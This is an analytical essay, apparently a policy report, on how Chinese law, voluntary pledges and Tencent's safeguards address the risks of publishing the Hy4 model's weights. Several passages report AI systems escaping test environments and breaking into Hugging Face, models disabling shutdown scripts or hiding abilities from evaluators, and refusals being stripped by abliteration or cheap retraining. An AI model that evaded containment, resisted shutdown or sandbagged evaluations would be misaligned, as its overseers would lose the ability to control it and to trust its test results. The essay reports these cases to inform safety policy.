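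The privacy law carries the largest fines. Grave breaches can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, which for Tencent could mean tens of billions of yuan. For most other breaches, losing access to users is a greater risk to Tencent than fines. 解 and 赵 describe how a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, because they lacked the required permits. The CAC also enforces the rules through campaigns. In 2025 it ran one against the misuse of AI and another on the algorithms of online platforms.

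Shenzhen's AI regulation, in force since November 2022, mainly promotes the industry. It gives local companies better access to public data and lets them pilot low-risk products before a national standard exists. It also provides for risk-based supervision and a city committee on AI ethics.

### Why the rules hardly touch published weights

Article 2 of China's generative AI measures (国家互联网信息办公室, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) limits them to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The first draft by the Cyberspace Administration of China had no such exclusion. The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 explain in *平衡与发展* (2023) that adding it eased the burden on research and on companies' internal tools. Tencent therefore does not have to file Hy4 for its employees to use it at work.

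By the same logic, uploading weights to Hugging Face probably doesn't require a filing either, because a file of parameters generates nothing until someone runs it. This is an inference, since the article doesn't mention open weights. If a company in Chengdu downloads Hy4 and opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, that company is the provider and must go through the assessment. A developer who does the same in Brazil for Brazilians has no obligations to the CAC. If either of them removes the model's safety training, the measures don't clearly require Tencent to act.

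Export law could fill part of this gap. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict deploying listed models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would also exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports.

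If the draft becomes law in this form, the Hy4 weights already online should be exempt. Tencent might need the simplified licence before releasing a future model, because that model would not yet be public. This would give the government a formal opportunity to refuse, which it lacks under the generative AI measures.

### Will Beijing restrict open models?

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out that Beijing can already stop a company from publishing model weights, by legal means or otherwise. Officials evidently found recent releases from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers acceptable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that officials have not decided how to balance openness against control.

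In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that open source should be encouraged, and he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Some observers concluded that his remark on open source settled the matter, but the phrase dates from a 2017 plan, before today's language models. The conference chair's statement, published by 新华网 as *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026), similarly supports open source "in a responsible way" and respect for companies' own choices, while calling on leading AI companies to fit their models with the necessary guardrails.

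China gains a lot from open releases. They spread Chinese technology around the world and may send customers to Chinese cloud companies such as Tencent. They also suit developers that lack the chips to serve many users while training the next model.

Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, nevertheless told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China may come to decide that open models are too dangerous to release as they approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos in cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to selected American organisations for similar reasons.

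The disagreement is largely about which danger would make officials act, and how soon. Webster doubts the common guess that they fear dissidents using uncensored models, because the state already monitors the platforms people would need to organise, and running the best models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more likely to make officials act, though an American and British government assessment in July still rated top Chinese models well behind in offensive cyber abilities.

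The evidence since then is mixed. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, got around the controls of a British government test environment in August. It also reported that Hugging Face used another open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents, because more restricted American models had been less useful.

A restriction seems more likely as Chinese models get better at hacking. It could only affect future releases, because nobody can recall the copies of Hy4 that people have already downloaded, and Hy4's Apache licence is irrevocable.

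### The Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official list of AI dangers, the third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, is guidance. The national cybersecurity standards committee (全国网络安全标准化技术委员会) released it as *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's direction. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in 第一财经's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), described its measures as suggestions. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) mentions that companies helped to draw it up but names none, so it is unclear whether Tencent took part.

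*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the second edition about the abuse of open-source models. According to the third edition, anyone can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy at once. The committee also criticises closed models because their safety rules are opaque and outsiders can hardly check them.

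The committee also warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and may develop faster than people can predict or control. Tencent presents an early version of this self-improvement as an achievement of Hy4. The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

Companies should build safety into every stage of a product, including design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun, an official at one of the institutes that drafted the framework, describes three layers of assessment: the company tests its own system, a third party verifies the results, and regulators make spot checks. This works well enough for Yuanbao because Tencent can correct it or switch it off. Withdrawing Hy4 would achieve much less because Tencent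 cannot recall the model's released weights, so nearly all the useful testing has to happen before release.

The CAC and other agencies issued separate guidelines in May 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep final authority over its decisions. They matter more to Tencent now that Hy4 can operate a computer.

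### What Tencent has pledged

Tencent has signed two Chinese pledges. It did not sign two comparable international or American ones when they were launched.

| Pledge | Main promises | Did Tencent sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Limits on severe risks, published safety frameworks | Not at the summit |
| AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 | Safety teams, testing before release, openness about risks | Yes |
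| Pledge on personal data in AI agents, July 2026 | Protection of personal information | Yes |
| White House superintelligence pledge, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside review, board oversight | No; its named signatories are American |

Tencent was one of the first 17 companies to sign the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. Signatories promise to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, to have specialists attack a model to find weaknesses before each release or update, to protect data and infrastructure, and to tell the public about a model's limitations and risks. They also promise "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". This goes further than the generative AI measures do on published weights, although each company decides what is appropriate.

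The Seoul commitments are stricter on severe risks. Their signatories agreed to set limits for these risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. The Chinese text includes only "realistic" risk baselines and does not specify when a company must stop. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to encourage the industry.

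The organisers of the Seoul pledge had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but Zhipu was the only Chinese company that signed there. The Hindu reported that Tencent is one of Zhipu's backers. By September 2025 the number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which does not name the new signatories.

In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety institutions, launched *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), an expanded version of the alliance's pledge. It adds promises to assess how people could abuse AI in high-risk situations and to cooperate internationally. Accounts differ on who accepted the new text. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes five companies joining the original 17, so Tencent would be included. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats it as a second round of commitments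 that DeepSeek did not join. Tencent's obligations would be similar either way, because the new text does not define the high-risk situations.

A year later, Tencent, Baidu and Meituan were among the first 31 signatories of the pledge on protecting personal information from misuse by agents, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). The subject is well chosen, because an agent that can read someone's screen and open their files has access to far more personal information than a chatbot does.

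None of these promises is legally binding, but Singer notes that an earlier pledge by the alliance contributed to China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The promise about open-source releases could become binding in the same way.

There is little public reporting on compliance. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices under the alliance's pledge, but the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) does not identify the companies. Concordia AI found the disclosures fairly generic and of little help in judging any individual company. CAICT drafted the pledge and collects the disclosures, but also works closely with the companies. In its January 2026 report, CAICT thanks Tencent for its support and presents a Tencent security scanner as an example for others to follow.

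CAICT suggests future tests of whether the disclosures are true. The White House pledge does provide for such checks, through independent outside reviewers and a board committee that must ensure problems are fixed. But it has no penalties either, according to 央视新闻's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026).

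## How does Tencent handle the risks of releasing models openly?

Once the weights of a model such as Hy4 are public, Tencent cannot see what people do with them, stop anyone from retraining the model, or take the files back. Others have already re-uploaded Hy4 preview in compressed form, so deleting the original would do little to limit access.

Most of Tencent's protections are in the services around the model. Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice-president, described them at a cybersecurity forum in September, according to 科学网's *腾讯朱殿君* (2026). Tencent isolates its training computers to prevent leaks of data and model files, runs models on protected hardware, and uses a firewall to check model inputs and outputs. For agents, it also blocks abnormal operations with a sandbox, requires separate permission for each tool, records what the agent does, and checks add-ons from other companies.

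These measures fit a view that has become more common among researchers. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, as saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. With an open-weight model, however, the person who downloads it builds that system.

| Safeguard | In Tencent's own services | In a downloaded copy |
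|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Helps | Helps until someone retrains the model or supplies the material |
| Training the model to refuse | Helps | Cheap to remove |
| Checking questions and answers | Tencent does it | Only if the user adds it |
| Sandboxes and permissions for agents | Tencent sets them | The user sets them |
| Watching for misuse and closing accounts | Possible | Impossible |
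| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible for existing copies |

A company that wants to publish a model's weights and still limit misuse has to do most of its safety work during training. Tencent began discussing this publicly with Hy4.

### What Tencent changed with Hy4

Tencent published the weights of Hy4 preview when it announced the model in August. The preview's model card has sections on benchmarks, deployment, fine-tuning and known limitations, but none on safety. The limitations it lists are that the model reasons for too long and checks its work too much.

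Tencent took more precautions with the final version in November. It limited Hy4's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). It filtered out material on writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission). Tencent said it recognised the risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities and was committed to a more responsible approach. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) also presents the limits as a precaution against cyberattacks and harmful biological research.

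Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, did this before Tencent. In October, it limited the offensive cyber abilities of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reuters connects the Chinese companies' new caution with the risk of losing control of AI. That connection makes sense, because a model needs some hacking ability to break out of a well-built sandbox.

Tencent filtered Hy4's training data, but some reports make the stronger claim that it removed the model's ability to hack. Filtering may not achieve that, because a model can learn a good deal about attacking software from ordinary programming. Hy4 is also much better at command-line work than its preview was. Attack and defence overlap in the training material too. Tencent lists proof-of-concept work among the defensive data it favoured. A proof of concept shows that a flaw is real, usually by triggering it, and an attacker can often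 build on it.

The timing of the filtering also matters. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from a vast amount of text. Hy4 has the same layers and dimensions as the preview and came out only about ten weeks later, so Tencent may well have continued training the preview rather than starting again. If the preview had already learned from offensive hacking material, filtering the later data would leave much of that knowledge in place. And even if Hy4 is much worse at hacking than the preview, an attacker can use the preview, which is still in circulation.

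The other change was the 16-day gap between Hy4's launch and the release of its weights. A gap like this lets Tencent watch how people use the model while it can still make corrections. But at the launch Tencent promised the weights "in the coming days", which suggests it had more or less decided to publish them already. TechNode reported a gap of two days for the smaller Hy4 flash. That is too short to learn much about rare but serious misuse.

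### What the safety card has to show

Before publishing Hy4's safety card, Tencent said the card would detail its evaluations of cyber and biological safety. According to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026), Tencent also said that Hy4's biological capabilities were far below high-risk thresholds because the model could not yet turn basic biological knowledge into protocols that someone could carry out.

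This is a sensible thing to measure, since knowing facts about a pathogen is very different from being able to work with it. But it is a limit on what the model can do, not a safeguard that might still hold when the model improves. The argument will no longer apply once a model can write good protocols.

An open model also requires more evidence than a closed one. For a closed model, testing the product that customers will use is mostly enough. For Hy4, testers need to know how dangerous the model could become after someone retrains it or connects it to specialised tools. TechNode noted that Tencent released fine-tuning resources with the weights and the safety card. Those resources have many legitimate uses, but they also make retraining foreseeable. A low risk score for the original Hy4 would therefore be weak reassurance unless a retrained version also scored low.

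The third-party verification that Chinese officials recommend would be especially useful for open models, because Tencent could do little about a mistake it discovered after release.

Some frontier evaluations cover dangers other than cyber and biological misuse, such as a model deceiving its developers, copying itself or carrying out AI research that nobody controls. These tests would be relevant to Hy4, which can operate a computer and which Tencent uses to improve its own training systems. Deception could also make the other tests unreliable, because a model that hides its abilities from evaluators could appear harmless in biology when it isn't.

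### Does filtering survive retraining?

A good deal of research supports filtering dangerous material out of training data. If a developer only trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the model still has the knowledge, and a little retraining can bring it out again. A technique called abliteration easily removes the refusals of open models, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other outlets' reporting. Someone would have to teach the material to a model that had never seen it.

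*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls strict filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open models and says developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights.

The best-known study of filtering pretraining data for language models is *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues (2025). They removed material with dangerous uses and found that the models did worse in that area but about as well elsewhere. When they retrained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to restore the missing ability, it took up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026). By comparison, a few hundred steps can be enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

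So filtering is far more durable than the alternatives, but retraining can still undo it cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about 50 dollars, assuming the person already has suitable data and knows how to use it.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that people can bypass filtering without retraining the model, because their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. This is a particular concern for a model like Hy4, which can take in about a million tokens at once and which Tencent has optimised for finding and combining information from several sources.

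Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran a newer and more controlled test on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as ordinary language models learn from text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a model trained on all the data with models trained on fewer viral proteins or none.

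The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins but worse on viral proteins, and the difference grew with model size. One test was to predict how mutations change a protein, scored by how closely the model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results. On viral proteins, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest. The score of a model trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071, though on other proteins it gained nearly as much as the unfiltered model.

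However, retroviruses accounted for most of the average loss, and the filter made almost no difference for some other virus families. On another test, predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, the largest model trained without viral proteins lost only 2.8 percentage points. A developer who checked only the average could easily conclude that a filter had removed an ability that was largely intact for some viruses.

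Retraining on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, for no more than about $80 of computing time even for the largest model. Retraining made the second-largest model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with what it regained.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to Hy4, which is far larger and learns from text, images and code. Larger protein models did cost more to retrain. If Hy4 needed the same 305 million tokens as the model in *Deep Ignorance*, retraining it would take about seven times as much computing, or roughly $350 worth, because it has 49 billion active parameters instead of 6.9 billion. The true cost is probably much higher, because the machines would have to hold all 770 billion parameters and a larger model may need more retraining. But a criminal group or a government could afford even $35,000, a hundred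 times that estimate, and a single group could pass the retrained model on to everyone else.

For someone trying to restore filtered knowledge to a model, getting the data may be harder than getting the computing power. I therefore expect filtering, if done thoroughly, to work better in biology than in cybersecurity. Penetration testing is an ordinary profession, so its courses, manuals and public exercises can easily replace filtered material, and the model's general coding ability provides much of the rest. The most dangerous biological knowledge is scarcer and depends more on specialist data. Tencent has so far described its filtering in detail only for cybersecurity.

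### What filtering costs defenders

Reverse engineering is the clearest example of the problem. Attackers use it to look for flaws and defenders use it to work out what malware does, so leaving it out of the training data probably makes Hy4 worse at both tasks.

When escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the company turned to GLM-5.2 only after commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code, according to Hall.

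Yao Shunyu has used this episode to argue for open models, according to Techkoll. His argument is good for GLM-5.2 but weaker for Hy4. Even if a filtered model doesn't refuse to examine malicious code, it may lack the knowledge to analyze it well. The more offensive knowledge Tencent removes, the less its model would help in the situation Yao describes. Defenders could retrain Hy4 themselves, but a company under attack has little time for that.

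### Yao Shunyu's argument for openness

At a science symposium in the autumn, Yao said that AI's cyber and biological capabilities "will reach a threshold where they can actually cause harm", as quoted by BigGo Finance. He expects this to happen soon, and he called on all Chinese and open-source AI companies to take it very seriously. He also thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is not large, which makes it difficult for a Chinese developer to treat dangerous capabilities as a problem only for American companies.

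American companies such as Anthropic have similar worries and conclude that the most advanced models must stay closed. Yao prefers a mix of open and closed models because it lets more people use the technology for defence. He considers biology a harder case than cybersecurity because attack and defence are more difficult to separate there.

There are good reasons to doubt that keeping models closed solves the problem. The model that attacked Hugging Face was closed, and its developer's control over the weights did not prevent the escape. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, also argues that closed models are not inherently safer. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted by Hall, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere, and he is uneasy about leaving the most powerful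 systems to a few companies.

Stoica's point applies to Tencent too. Three open-weight models scored higher than Hy4 on the Vals Index in early November, so withholding Hy4 alone would have denied attackers little. But only a handful of companies produce the best open models, and each can use the others' releases to justify its own. If they all filtered carefully, or held back models that failed their tests, attackers would have to use older ones. Moonshot and Tencent took similar steps within about a month of each other, which is at least a start.

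The best reply to Yao on cybersecurity is that providers can give defenders access without giving it to everyone. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some closed providers already offer special access to researchers who work on defence, though academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Such schemes depend on the provider's judgement of who deserves access and may be slow in an emergency, whereas defenders can use an open model without asking permission. I think Yao therefore has a reasonable case on cybersecurity, at least while open models are not the most capable ones available for attacks.

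His case is much weaker for biology, partly for the reason he gives himself, and the Hugging Face example has no obvious biological counterpart. Defenders clearly benefit when a company can use a model to find a software flaw and send out a fix within hours. A vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute, so giving everyone the same model might help an attacker well before it helped the public.

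Tencent's own plans could bring that problem closer. Yao wants to run an "autonomous science lab" that carries out complex experiments from beginning to end. Such a lab would need to turn biological knowledge into workable protocols, and Tencent says Hy4 is safe because it cannot do this. Tencent has also released HyCell, an open model of single cells developed with Hy4's help. Nothing suggests that HyCell is dangerous, but the company clearly intends its models to become better at biology.

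Chinese companies have begun to acknowledge the danger together. In early November, the World Internet Conference, an international forum hosted by China, presented a safety report on frontier AI. Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba helped draft it, according to BigGo Finance. The report says AI's growing ability in tasks such as designing pathogens could create major public health risks.

Webster regards it as unsettled whether the Chinese government will restrict open models. If it doesn't, Tencent's decision about whether to release its models openly will get harder with each generation. Hy4 was weak at biology, so its release was fairly easy to defend. If a successor can write usable protocols, Tencent will have to keep the weights private or rely on a filter that others could probably undo at modest cost.
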